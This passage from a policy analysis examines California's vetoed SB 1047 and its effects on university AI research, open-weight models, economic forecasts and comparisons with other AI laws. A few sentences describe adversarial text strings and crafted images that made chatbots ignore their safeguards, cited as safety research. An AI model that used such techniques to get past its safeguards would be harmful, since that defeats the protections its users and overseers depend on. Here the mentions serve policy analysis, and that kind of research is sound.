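CalCompute did not receive the money in 2026. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which was campaigning for the appropriation and looking for candidates to fill the seats, said nobody could form the consortium without the funding. The state then left CalCompute out of its budget during a review in May, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026).

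An independent group that had been working with the Government Operations Agency decided to form its own consortium, with the agency's approval. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that the group already had the necessary connections. It includes researchers from seven Californian universities, among them members of Li's institute at Stanford, and people from Empire AI, a similar initiative in New York. A group also sought private money on Manifund, a charitable funding website, to write the report that SB 53 calls for. The law did not yet require anyone to write it, because the legislature had not funded the official consortium.

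The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, a page that tracks reports owed to the legislature, showed no CalCompute framework in August 2026. On December 1, Romo's consortium still expected to finish its report by January 1. The consortium plans to map which California institutions have computing power, which need it, and how they could share it. Such a map would measure the gap between universities and companies much better than a count of notable models.

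In a report published on November 16, 2026, the Government Operations Agency recommended that the state own and operate the CalCompute cluster and let independent researchers use it to test advanced AI systems and look for security risks. The agency proposed funding this with a surcharge on the fees AI developers pay independent organizations to check their models. Romo supported the recommendations but thought safety testing was only a small part of what the public needed from CalCompute.

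## Open-weight models in academic research

Opponents of SB 1047 expected most of the damage to universities to come indirectly, through the models researchers download. Representative Zoe Lofgren made most of this argument in her August 7 letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that smaller companies have advanced models only because bigger companies share them, that the bill would make the bigger companies liable for misuse, and that their "natural response" would be to stop sharing them. In a comment on the veto letter, Siddhartha Jain applied much the same reasoning to open-source research.

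Several studies measure how much research uses open models, and download counts and benchmark rankings show who supplies them. Because SB 1047 never took effect, any account of how companies would have responded is conjecture based on what they said and how they behaved elsewhere. Any estimate of the harm to research is therefore also conjecture.

### How much research uses open models

*The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model Usage in Science* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest count. The researchers listed 1,942 foundation models, large pretrained models that can be adapted to many tasks, and found 268,694 papers that cited them. They then used a classifier on the sentences around each citation to separate papers that used or adapted a model from those that only mentioned it. Counting every citation would have overstated use by 141 percent. Of the models that scientists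 had adopted since 2019, 92 percent had open weights.

This supports Li less than it seems to, because most of those models were nothing like the ones SB 1047 was about. The most popular included ResNet-152, which classifies images, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Even in 2024, nearly three-quarters of the adopted models had fewer than a billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text. A model with a billion parameters would therefore need about 17 quadrillion tokens to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, over a thousand times the leaked figure for GPT-4. The bill therefore posed no threat to research that relies on models this small.

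Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched the full text of 21 million papers for the names of large language models. Classifiers discarded false matches (such as "solar" when it didn't refer to the model SOLAR), passing mentions, and statements that an author had used ChatGPT to help write the paper. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model as a research tool or studied one.

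In the first half of 2026, 44 percent of papers that used a single model family used an open-weight one. Among papers that used several families, often to compare them, 87 percent included at least one open-weight family. Across both groups, about 72 percent of papers used an open-weight model. Among single-family papers with enough data on their authors, the open-weight share rose from 13 percent in 2023 to 36 percent in 2026.

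*Open and Closed Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) reports a cruder count from before Li's op-ed, based on a search of the titles and abstracts of 2.94 million preprints up to June 1, 2024. The search found 2,982 preprints that named only closed models, 2,283 that named only open ones and 933 that named both, so about half of these preprints named an open model. A preprint can name a model without using it, but open models clearly had a large place in AI research by then.

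Researchers can also use an open model without needing one. A researcher might choose Alibaba's Qwen because it is cheap or handles Chinese well, and switch to a closed model if Qwen disappeared. Dunivin found that papers from Chinese institutions were much more likely than others to use Chinese open models, but not other open models, which suggests that openness was not the main attraction. The 44 percent figure therefore probably overstates the share of these papers that needed open weights.

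None of these studies counted courses or students, so Li's claim that universities need open models for teaching still rests on her experience, though it may well be right.

### What closed models do not allow

In *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked what researchers do with model weights that they could not do without them. They reviewed about 550 papers, published between 2019 and 2024, that named one of eight open model families in the title or abstract. They kept the 258 that needed access to the weights and read each one to see how researchers had used the model.

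| Kind of work | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through a closed model's interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | In a limited form |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% | In a limited form |
| Compressing the model to run on less hardware | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Further general training on large datasets | 8% | No |
| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Testing performance on different hardware | 1% | No |

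(Many papers did more than one of these.) The reviewers also read 137 papers that used closed models. Almost all of that work was prompting, or sending a model text or images and studying its output. The reviewers had to search separately to find eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model. Companies that sell fine-tuning disclose little or nothing about their methods, so a scientist can't be sure what caused the result.

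The percentages cover only papers that Miller and colleagues selected because the research needed model weights, so they don't show what share of all AI research needs weights. The counts for each model family are a better guide. Of the 100 most-cited papers that named Llama 2, one of Meta's open models, 58 needed the weights. For Llama 3, the number was 50.

Some safety research is impossible without access to a model's weights. One group in the sample edited individual layers of a model and found that even small changes could produce harmful answers about biotechnology and finance. Another used its knowledge of a model's internals to design images that controlled the model's output more than 80 percent of the time. Joseph Gonzalez told Newsom that safety research needs open models, which is true of work like this but not of all safety research. Anyone with access to a closed model can test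 how it responds to dangerous requests.

Closed models also make replication difficult. When a company retires an old version, nobody can repeat the experiments that relied on it. For reasons like this, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) advises researchers to use open weights wherever they can, and reviewers to treat unjustified reliance on closed models as grounds for rejecting a paper. If journals followed that advice, science would depend more on open models.

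### Who supplies the strongest open models

In the summer of 2024, Meta was the most important American developer of open-weight models. It released Llama 3.1 in July, and *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI, called the largest version by far the most powerful open-weight model yet. Meta had trained that version with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the bill's threshold, but the next generation could easily have crossed it.

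According to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), three of the six best open models in August 2024 were Chinese. Ion Stoica, the Berkeley professor listed first on the veto letter, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year.

Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese models overtook American ones anyway. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in early 2025, which prompted a wave of open releases by its domestic rivals. By September 2025, Qwen had replaced Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to an analysis by Li's institute reported in The Decoder. Stoica forecast what would happen if the bill passed, so this doesn't refute him, and the bill might have made the change faster.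 But the change happened without the bill, so if SB 1047 had passed, it would have been a mistake to blame it for a similar outcome.

The strongest open models of 2026 have come from China:

- In April, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 came within three points of the best closed models in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026), an independent test.
- In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 led the open models with a score of 51, seven points ahead of its nearest rivals, as WinBuzzer's *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens* (2026) reported.
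- In July, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which ranked third among all models, open or closed, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).
- By late November, Moonshot had also published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes as the largest open model in the world. In Moonshot's own tests, Willison (2026) notes, it was about level with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

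Xinhua and People's Daily are Chinese state media and have an interest in this story, but Xinhua takes its ranking from Artificial Analysis and its download figures from Hugging Face. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over the previous year, according to the Hugging Face figures. American companies still publish open models, and Understanding AI lists 2025 releases by OpenAI, IBM, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

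Researchers' choice of open-weight models changed with the supply. Dunivin found that among papers using a single model family, Llama's share peaked at 12 percent in 2025 and fell to 8.6 percent in 2026, while Qwen's reached 22 percent. Chinese models made up about 60 percent of the open-weight choices in these papers in 2026.

This limits what a California law could do. SB 1047 would have applied to any developer doing business in the state, but California courts would have had little power over a Beijing company that published its weights online. If Meta had stopped publishing its weights, both researchers and anyone planning an attack could have used Qwen or Kimi instead, which weakens the case for the bill as well as the case against it.

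Chinese models would not have been an easy replacement for every researcher. Dunivin estimates that among papers from 2026 with no visible link to China, 9.2 percent used a Chinese open model and 18.5 percent used some other open model. These estimates are rough because affiliations were missing for most of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the open model families of three Californian companies, together appeared in 11 percent of all papers that year that used only one model family. That is a meaningful share, though few of those papers could have involved a model large enough for the bill to cover.

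### Would liability have stopped companies from publishing?

In June 2024, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told Wiener that SB 1047 placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Sherman also argued that the bill would discourage the release of models like Llama, Local News Matters reported. Meta was lobbying against the bill at the time, and neither article reports that it had decided to withhold a particular model. Wiener replied that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing". That is true of most releases, but a company can still decide that a legal release is too risky.

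Understanding AI expected Meta's lawyers to read the rules on derivatives as cautiously as possible. It was also unclear whether Meta could defend itself in court by citing a model's benefits, such as helping people find and fix security holes. Courts normally weigh benefits against risks in negligence cases, so the August change to "reasonable care" probably helped Meta here.

Meta also had business reasons to publish its model weights. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in July 2024 that the company had saved billions of dollars by sharing its data center designs and letting suppliers standardize on them. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been about $49 million for a model that cost as much to train as Grok 4.

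Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, predicted in *California's proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk* that some developers would "simply refrain from releasing cutting-edge AI products". He based this partly on the bill's perjury penalty, which the August amendments removed.

Lofgren cited the only actual case of a withheld release. Meta had just decided not to release its multimodal models, which handle both images and text, in Europe, and she blamed Europe's "precautionary rules". The case shows that a company will hold back an open model for legal reasons, but not that liability for misuse was the reason, because Lofgren did not say which rules Meta objected to. Meta still released Llama 3.1 the same month. It could leave out Europe, but leaving out California would probably not have worked for a company with its headquarters there. If Meta had found SB 1047 intolerable,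 it might have had to withhold the weights from everyone.

Companies also close their models when no such law applies. OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages during 2019, holding back the largest version for months because it feared misuse. It then kept the weights of GPT-3 and GPT-4 private. Miller and colleagues think companies limit access to closed models to protect their intellectual property, competitive position and revenue. Understanding AI suggested another possible reason, that training might become too expensive for anyone to give the results away. So if SB 1047 had become law and Meta had then stopped publishing its best models, it would have been hard to tell whether the law was the cause.

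The bill would plausibly have deterred some releases, since it would have made publishing a large model riskier and more expensive. There is very little evidence for Lofgren's stronger claim that developers would stop releasing open models.

### The federal report on open weights

Lofgren also cited a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce. President Biden had ordered a review of open-weight models in October 2023, and the agency received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) came out in July, a week before her letter. It assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions then or to rule them out in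 the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and restrict some models if the risks grew large enough.

NTIA largely agreed with the bill's opponents on research. It expected restrictions to make advanced models less transparent and to slow work on safety, security and bias, though it said narrow restrictions might do less harm than broad ones.

Whether SB 1047 was a restriction of this sort is debatable. NTIA's examples included bans on publishing weights, export controls and licensing. The bill had no export controls or licences, but it forbade releases that left an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is a conditional ban. But NTIA also wanted the government to encourage audits and disclosures, and to compel them where appropriate. It wanted criteria for deciding which models needed testing before anyone published their weights. These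 proposals closely resemble parts of SB 1047. A fact sheet from NTIA (2024) limited the advice against restrictions to "currently available systems", and the bill covered none of those. The report therefore gives the bill's opponents less support than Lofgren suggested.

NTIA also accepted the main factual point of the bill's supporters, that a developer cannot take back published weights and that other people can remove a model's safeguards. This is a problem for a policy of watching and waiting. NTIA admitted that evidence of a serious danger might appear only after someone had built or released the model, when it would be too late to restrict it. Bengio had this in mind when he argued that open source is not an end in itself.

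### The letter from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face

On August 8, 2024, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face told Wiener that parts of the bill would "directly harm the research, academic, and small business communities" that depend on open-source technology. They supported the bill's goals and praised CalCompute. Their letter is more useful than most of the opposition's because it asked for specific changes:

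- a fuller definition of "reasonable assurance", written with the open-source, academic and business communities;
- another look at the duty to identify tests that could give such assurance, especially for derivatives;
- a legal requirement to keep the thresholds up to date, in consultation with academics and others;
- a broader definition of open-source AI that included models released with some restrictions on use.

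The August 19 amendments partly met the requests about "reasonable assurance" and the thresholds, but developers still had to test for risks from derivatives. Mozilla (2024) warned on August 30 that the bill could seriously harm open source.

The letter cited a set of medical chatbots and a model trained on descriptions of molecules as evidence that open models help science. Those examples show that such models are useful, but not that SB 1047 would have made them scarcer. The letter also compared an AI developer to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison illustrates how hard it is to control a general-purpose tool, but the bill asked developers only about critical harms, which are far more serious than a ransom note.

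Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, had raised a different point in July. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that Jernite noted that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train large models, and said that these play an "indispensable role" in understanding the technology. Such groups have no product to sell, so they would have had less reason than Meta to accept the cost of audits and the risk of lawsuits. In 2024, though, no such group had trained a model big enough for the bill to cover.

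### What researchers might have lost

If American companies had stopped publishing covered models, as opponents predicted, researchers would still have had every model that was already public, and companies could still have published smaller ones. According to Understanding AI, the most likely result was a split market, with strong closed models and much weaker open ones.

Much academic work would have continued in that market. Most of the models that Miller and colleagues studied had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough to run on one chip or a small cluster. By the same rule of thumb, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 240 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, around 18 times the leaked figure for GPT-4. A chemist who fine-tunes models of this size would have lost little at first, though those models might have fallen further behind the best closed ones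 every year.

Research that needs the strongest models would have suffered more. A scientist studying how a model plans a complicated cyberattack can't learn much from the internals of a model too weak to plan one. Prompting a strong closed model would show the plans it produces but little about how it produces them.

Trišović and colleagues found some evidence that, more generally, access to larger models matters. In their data, papers that used a model with ten times as many parameters received about 1.3 times as many citations. But papers that used larger models also had more authors, so larger and perhaps richer research groups may explain part of the difference.

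Many universities would have struggled to use the largest open models even without SB 1047. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips before the model was run, and fine-tuning it would take many more chips.

Companies could also have shared weights privately with vetted researchers, an option NTIA's report mentions. A university laboratory could then study a strong model's internals, but other scientists could not check its results unless the company gave them access too. The company would also choose who could look for faults in its own product.

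## Economic forecasts and comparisons with other laws

The predictions about open models were part of a broader claim that SB 1047 would hold back innovation and drive AI companies out of California. Opponents supported this claim with an economic forecast. The four professors rejected the claim, partly by comparing the bill with foreign laws and with promises companies had already made.

### The Encina study

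Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a set of six slides dated August 12, forecast that "substantial portions" of California's AI industries would close or leave the state because of SB 1047.

The slides do not name a client, but the California Foundation for Commerce and Education very probably paid for the study. The foundation, a research group affiliated with the California Chamber of Commerce, lists the study among its own reports. It had also commissioned two studies of other bills from Encina in 2023, according to CalChamber's *Economic Analyses Assess Job Loss, Budget Impact of Job Killer Bills*. The Chamber led the business coalition against SB 1047, and CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* reported the forecast without mentioning the connection.

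Unlike the SB 1047 study, the 2023 studies contained calculations. For a bill on workplace arbitration, Encina Advisors assumed that disputes worth $306,856 on average would take at least a year longer to resolve, and estimated that the state would lose between 4,600 and 18,300 jobs. A reader who doubted the assumption could change it and recalculate the job losses. For SB 1047, Encina wrote that the industry was too young for the loss to be easy to quantify, and did not estimate how many companies would leave, which ones, or when.

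Most of the slides describe the industry's size. California had 32 of the 50 most promising private AI companies on a *Forbes* list, and startups in the San Francisco Bay Area received 52.6 percent of the world's AI startup funding in 2023. These figures show how much California could lose without estimating the likelihood of that loss. They are equally consistent with a forecast that companies would stay, since companies that cluster in such an expensive place presumably have strong reasons to be there.

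Some of the figures are also unreliable. The study attributes 59 percent of American AI job postings to the Bay Area and, a few lines later, 15.31 percent to all of California. The numbers come from different datasets, but the study does not explain the discrepancy. It also says the state's capital gains taxes rose 32 percent, from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion. The increase is actually about 132 percent, and CalChamber repeated the mistake.

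The figures for jobs (111,259) and state income tax ($1.86 billion) cover an official industry category that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, but also most other research and development in engineering and the physical and life sciences. The study does not estimate what share of these jobs would leave California, so its figures are compatible with either a small or a large loss. The state would lose about 1,100 jobs and $19 million a year in income tax if 1 percent of the jobs disappeared, and about 56,000 jobs and $930 million a year if half did.

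Encina Advisors gave two main reasons why companies might leave. One was that startups could not be sure the bill exempted them. The study took this from an article in which Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed the bill, asked whether the $100 million threshold included salaries, data and earlier training runs. The bill's final text counts only the cost of the computing used to train the model, which excludes salaries and data but leaves some doubt about earlier runs. A startup would need to spend close to $100 million on computing before that doubt mattered.

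The stronger reason was that a developer may be unable to affirm that its model poses no unreasonable risk if safeguards fail easily. In 2023, researchers had found strings of apparently meaningless text that made several leading chatbots ignore their safeguards. Encina Advisors wrote that moving within the United States "could be attractive" but did not address the fact that relocating would not have exempted a company from the bill.

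The summary is also much more confident than the analysis behind it. The analysis suggests that companies *could* relocate and that developers *might* be unable to comply, while the summary states that companies *will* close or leave. CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025) complained that SB 1047 had changed so often that its full impact was difficult to analyze, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast CalChamber had publicized the year before.

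The staff of the California State Assembly committee that reviewed the bill in June had asserted that it would not create "exorbitant costs" for startups training large models. Settling that disagreement would have required an estimate of what the protocols, tests and audits would cost. Encina Advisors did not attempt one, so its study adds little more than a description of the industry to the opponents' prediction.

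### Was the bill stricter than European law?

Bengio and colleagues wrote in a letter that SB 1047 was less restrictive than similar regulations in Europe and China. NetChoice (2024), the R Street Institute and their allies told Newsom in a coalition letter that some of the bill's mandates "exceed even those of the EU AI Act". Neither letter named a provision to support its comparison.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's general law on AI. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as medical devices. It also regulates general-purpose models and places the heaviest duties on those with "systemic risk". The table compares those duties with the final text of SB 1047.

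| Subject | SB 1047 | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million, or a large fine-tune | Presumed above 10^25 operations; regulators can add smaller models |
| Harms | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage by listed routes, or comparable harm | Also harm to fundamental rights and society |
| Testing and reducing risk | Required | Required |
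| Cybersecurity | Required | Required |
| Full shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk remains | No equivalent ban, but regulators can request withdrawal |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Operators of computing clusters | Must identify large customers | No equivalent duty |
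| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European law is far broader than SB 1047. Its threshold is a tenth as high, and the law firm Freshfields notes that this captures many more models than the 10^26 threshold California later adopted in SB 53. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Euronews (2024) that Europe's idea of systemic risk includes structural discrimination as well as mass casualties. Li had criticized SB 1047 for leaving out bias, so on that point she should have preferred the European approach.

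Fines under Article 101 of the EU AI Act can also be much larger than SB 1047's civil penalties. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to 3 percent of that revenue, or $600 million. Under SB 1047, the maximum civil penalty for a model that cost $500 million to train was $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. When the 3 percent rule determines the maximum European fine, SB 1047's maximum first penalty would exceed it only if training the model cost more than 30 percent of the company's annual revenue. The EU can also fine a developer for an intentional or negligent breach that has harmed nobody. However, SB 1047 also allowed the Attorney General to seek damages and punitive damages, and after a catastrophe these could have been larger than any European fine.

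NetChoice was nevertheless right that SB 1047 was stricter in places. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington research institute's 2026 comparison of nine frameworks, finds that SB 1047's kill switch went well beyond anything negotiators considered for the EU Act, and that the EU Act does not require outside evaluations. Communications of the ACM's *California's AI Act Vetoed* lists independent audits among the features the two laws shared, but the EU Act's outside assessments apply to certain high-risk uses of AI, not to general-purpose models as such.

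The same article states that the AI Act does not address fine-tuning. This is slightly overstated, because the Act's preamble limits the duties of someone who modifies a model to the modification itself. SB 1047 was stricter on this point, since a large enough fine-tune created a new covered model with a full set of duties.

The laws also differ on when regulation begins. SB 1047 would have required security, a shutdown capability and a written protocol before training. The text in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although the EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that arise from development. A company that trained a model and never released it would generally have had more obligations in California than in the EU.

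Even for incident reporting, it is hard to say which law is stricter. A "serious incident" in Europe can involve one death or serious injury, far below the scale of a critical harm under SB 1047. But the European definition requires that the incident led to harm, while SB 1047 also covered events that only made a critical harm more likely, such as the theft of a model's weights.

The professors were right that Europe regulated AI more heavily overall, but their comparison does not show that SB 1047 would have added little to a company's existing burden. A company that already complied with European law would still have needed a shutdown capability and an annual audit, and would have faced the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The European duties for systemic-risk models did not apply until August 2025, a year after the professors wrote. Europe had also proposed a separate directive on liability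 for AI, which *Catastrophic Liability* notes it abandoned in 2025. (*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is a paper on managing the risks of advanced AI.)

China's rules are harder to compare with SB 1047. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must follow rules on what the chatbot can say. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also undergo a security assessment and file information about its algorithm with the authorities. SB 1047 contained neither speech rules nor an approval step, so the professors were right about an ordinary public chatbot. But the Chinese measures mainly concern content and data and have no equivalent of SB 1047's shutdown duty or annual audit. They also exclude universities and companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China.

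### What companies had already promised

The professors were more accurate in claiming that large developers had already promised to take many of the bill's measures. In July 2023, seven companies told the White House that they would test models before release, partly with outside experts, and protect unreleased weights from theft. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies went further, promising to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models was therefore close to what its main targets had already accepted in principle.

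CSIS found four measures in every framework it compared, including SB 1047 and the Seoul commitments: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. A company that kept its Seoul commitments would already have done much of the work needed for SB 1047's safety protocol.

SB 1047 would have added to the Seoul commitments by requiring a shutdown capability, annual audits, incident reports to the Attorney General and protection for whistleblowers. It would also have allowed a court to decide that a company's threshold for acceptable risk was too high, whereas the Seoul commitments let a company set and revise its own threshold. For a company's lawyers, that was probably a more serious change than any additional test.

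The California Legislature later supported the professors' complaint about relying on promises. Its findings in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) call voluntary safety frameworks industry best practice, but say that not all developers' reporting was consistent and sufficient to protect the public.

### Aircraft, medicines and public confidence

The professors' comparison of AI with aircraft and medicines is good evidence that regulation does not necessarily destroy an industry, since people still build aircraft and invent drugs. It is weaker support for SB 1047, because regulators must certify an airliner before it carries passengers and approve a drug before a company can sell it, whereas the professors praised SB 1047 for requiring no such permission. The safety record of a licensing system cannot show that a much lighter system would work.

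Their Boeing example has a related problem. They blamed the company's failures on self-regulation, but earlier in the letter they praised SB 1047 for relying on "company self-assessments of risk". The bill's annual audits would eventually have made its approach less like Boeing's self-regulation.

These industries also do not show how regulation affects innovation. Aircraft became safer while engines, navigation and pilot training improved, and nobody can observe the same industry without its regulators. NetChoice made the opposite mistake when it blamed regulation for Europe's weaker technology sector, since Europe also differs from California in its capital markets, languages and universities. To isolate the effect of regulation, a study needs to compare similar companies that face different rules.

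Many French labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that firms just below this threshold were less likely to innovate, apparently because growing would bring them under the rules. It estimated that the rules reduced innovation in the whole economy by between 5 and 6 percent. This is fairly good evidence that a threshold can discourage growth, and a developer might have kept a model's training cost just below $100 million to avoid SB 1047. But the bill would have affected only a small number of unusually rich firms, whereas the French rules affected a very large number of ordinary ones.

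*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022), a study of medical implants, is closer to the argument about open models. Around 1990, American chemical companies that supplied materials for implants suddenly faced a much higher risk of lawsuits. New patents for implants then fell sharply compared with those for other medical devices, even though the implant makers' own legal risk had not changed. The suppliers' patenting did not fall significantly. Implants were a tiny market for the suppliers, so they had little reason to risk being sued by staying in it.

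This resembles Lofgren's argument that Meta would stop sharing models if it could be liable for what others did with them. A free model brings in no direct revenue, much as implants brought in very little for a chemical company. The study makes her argument more believable, but it cannot be used to estimate how large SB 1047's effect would have been. The bill's safety duties concerned only catastrophic harms, and only the Attorney General could sue over them, whereas any injured patient could sue over an implant.

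Galasso and Luo found a more encouraging effect in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021). After news reports in 2009 that hospital scanners had given patients too much radiation, companies developed more technology to reduce radiation and brought more new products to market. Bengio had expected SB 1047 to encourage similar work on AI safety, but the study measured the effect of public alarm rather than of a new law.

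It also complicates the professors' claim that SB 1047 would help AI companies by restoring public confidence. In the scanner case, companies innovated because confidence had fallen. The legislature repeated the professors' idea in SB 53, whose findings state that public trust "would significantly benefit" from more information about advanced AI. That is plausible, but information about dangerous capabilities could also make people trust AI less. The professors offered no evidence on which effect would be larger, or that companies were losing customers because of low confidence.

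### How other laws treat universities

Li feared that SB 1047 would eventually regulate academic models directly. Three other laws show different ways of handling this.

| Law | Main threshold | Treatment of universities |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations and $100 million | No exemption; public universities probably not covered |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations for the heaviest duties | Excludes models made and used solely for scientific research |
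| SB 53 (California, 2025) | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | No exemption |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as SB 53 | Exempts New York universities doing academic research |

The EU AI Act's research exclusion depends on a model's purpose, so the Act would not apply to a very large model that a university trained solely to study proteins. The exclusion becomes less certain if the university publishes the weights and companies start using them, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on supplying a model "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include giving it away. The preamble also states that a model loses the protection for earlier research once somebody places it on the market. *Catastrophic Liability* adds that the Act envisages simpler compliance for non-commercial research, though a professor would still want legal advice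 on what counts as commercial.

SB 53 instead bases its heaviest duties on revenue. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, have to publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. The others have much lighter duties. They must publish basic information, such as the model's intended uses and a way to contact them, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. An ordinary model card, the short description that researchers often publish with a model, can satisfy the publication requirement.

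SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold helps startups more than universities. Stanford takes in far more than that each year, so if its income counts as gross revenue, it would have the same duties as a large company once it trained a big enough model. SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's $100 million cost test, so the concern that Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face raised about cheaper computing applies to SB 53, although it was a weak objection to SB 1047. However, exceeding the computing threshold has much milder consequences under SB 53.

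The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California's SB 53 has no such exemption. New York's exemption does not mention universities in other states or cover a university's commercial work. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives January 1, 2027 as the law's effective date, so nobody has yet had to test what counts as academic research.

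SB 1047 could have included a similar sentence, with a broader version for nonprofit consortia. That would have addressed most of Li's concern about future academic models without much weakening the bill's purpose, because no university was close to the threshold. A careful drafter might still have required basic security, since a thief can misuse a dangerous model's weights whether they came from a university or a company.

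To address her other worry, that companies would stop publishing the models academics use, the legislature would have had to protect the companies as well as exempt universities. Congress did something similar for medical implants in 1998, when it shielded suppliers of implant materials from many lawsuits. A similar shield in SB 1047 would have made Meta more willing to publish, but Bengio and Aaronson considered responsibility for dangerous releases essential, and the shield would have removed it. A narrower option is to make it easier to share models privately. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, giving someone a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as "deployment", which helps safety researchers but not a biologist who wants to use the model for something else.

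### SB 53 as a test of SB 1047

SB 53, which became law, leaves out nearly everything that opponents of SB 1047 said would cause damage. If AI companies stay in California and keep publishing models under SB 53, that would therefore be weak evidence that the opponents were wrong.

SB 53 mainly requires developers to write a safety framework, follow it and publish information. It does not require a shutdown capability or annual audits, ban releases that pose an unreasonable risk, or make developers take reasonable care to stop strangers from misusing modified copies. *Simple summary of AI safety laws* likewise finds that the current American laws do not require a kill switch and mostly leave liability for harm unchanged. A company that feared publishing weights under SB 1047 has little reason to fear doing so under SB 53.

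SB 53's penalties are also far smaller than SB 1047's. A late amendment cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For a model that cost as much to train as Grok 4, SB 1047's maximum for a first violation would have been about 49 times as high.

Legislators also wrote SB 53 after seeing which parts of SB 1047 companies had fought. CSIS observes that the most burdensome proposals failed, while those that matched industry practice became law. A law that mostly requires what companies already do should change their behaviour very little, so both supporters and opponents of SB 1047 would expect the lack of an exodus.

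Companies stayed in California after SB 53, but this does not support the conclusion that they would have stayed under SB 1047, a stricter law. Departures because of SB 53 would have been more useful evidence, since SB 1047 would probably have driven out at least as many companies.

Other laws may provide better tests of particular provisions. CSIS reports that Illinois has approved SB 315, a law that requires outside evaluation, so researchers could eventually measure what audits cost and whether companies delay models because of them. None of the newer bills CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes a kill switch requirement, so the provision that worried Li most may remain untested.

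### The "within a year" prediction

The professors wrote on August 7, 2024 that removing the bill's basic measures would be a "historic mistake", and that this would become more evident "within a year", when more capable AI systems appeared.

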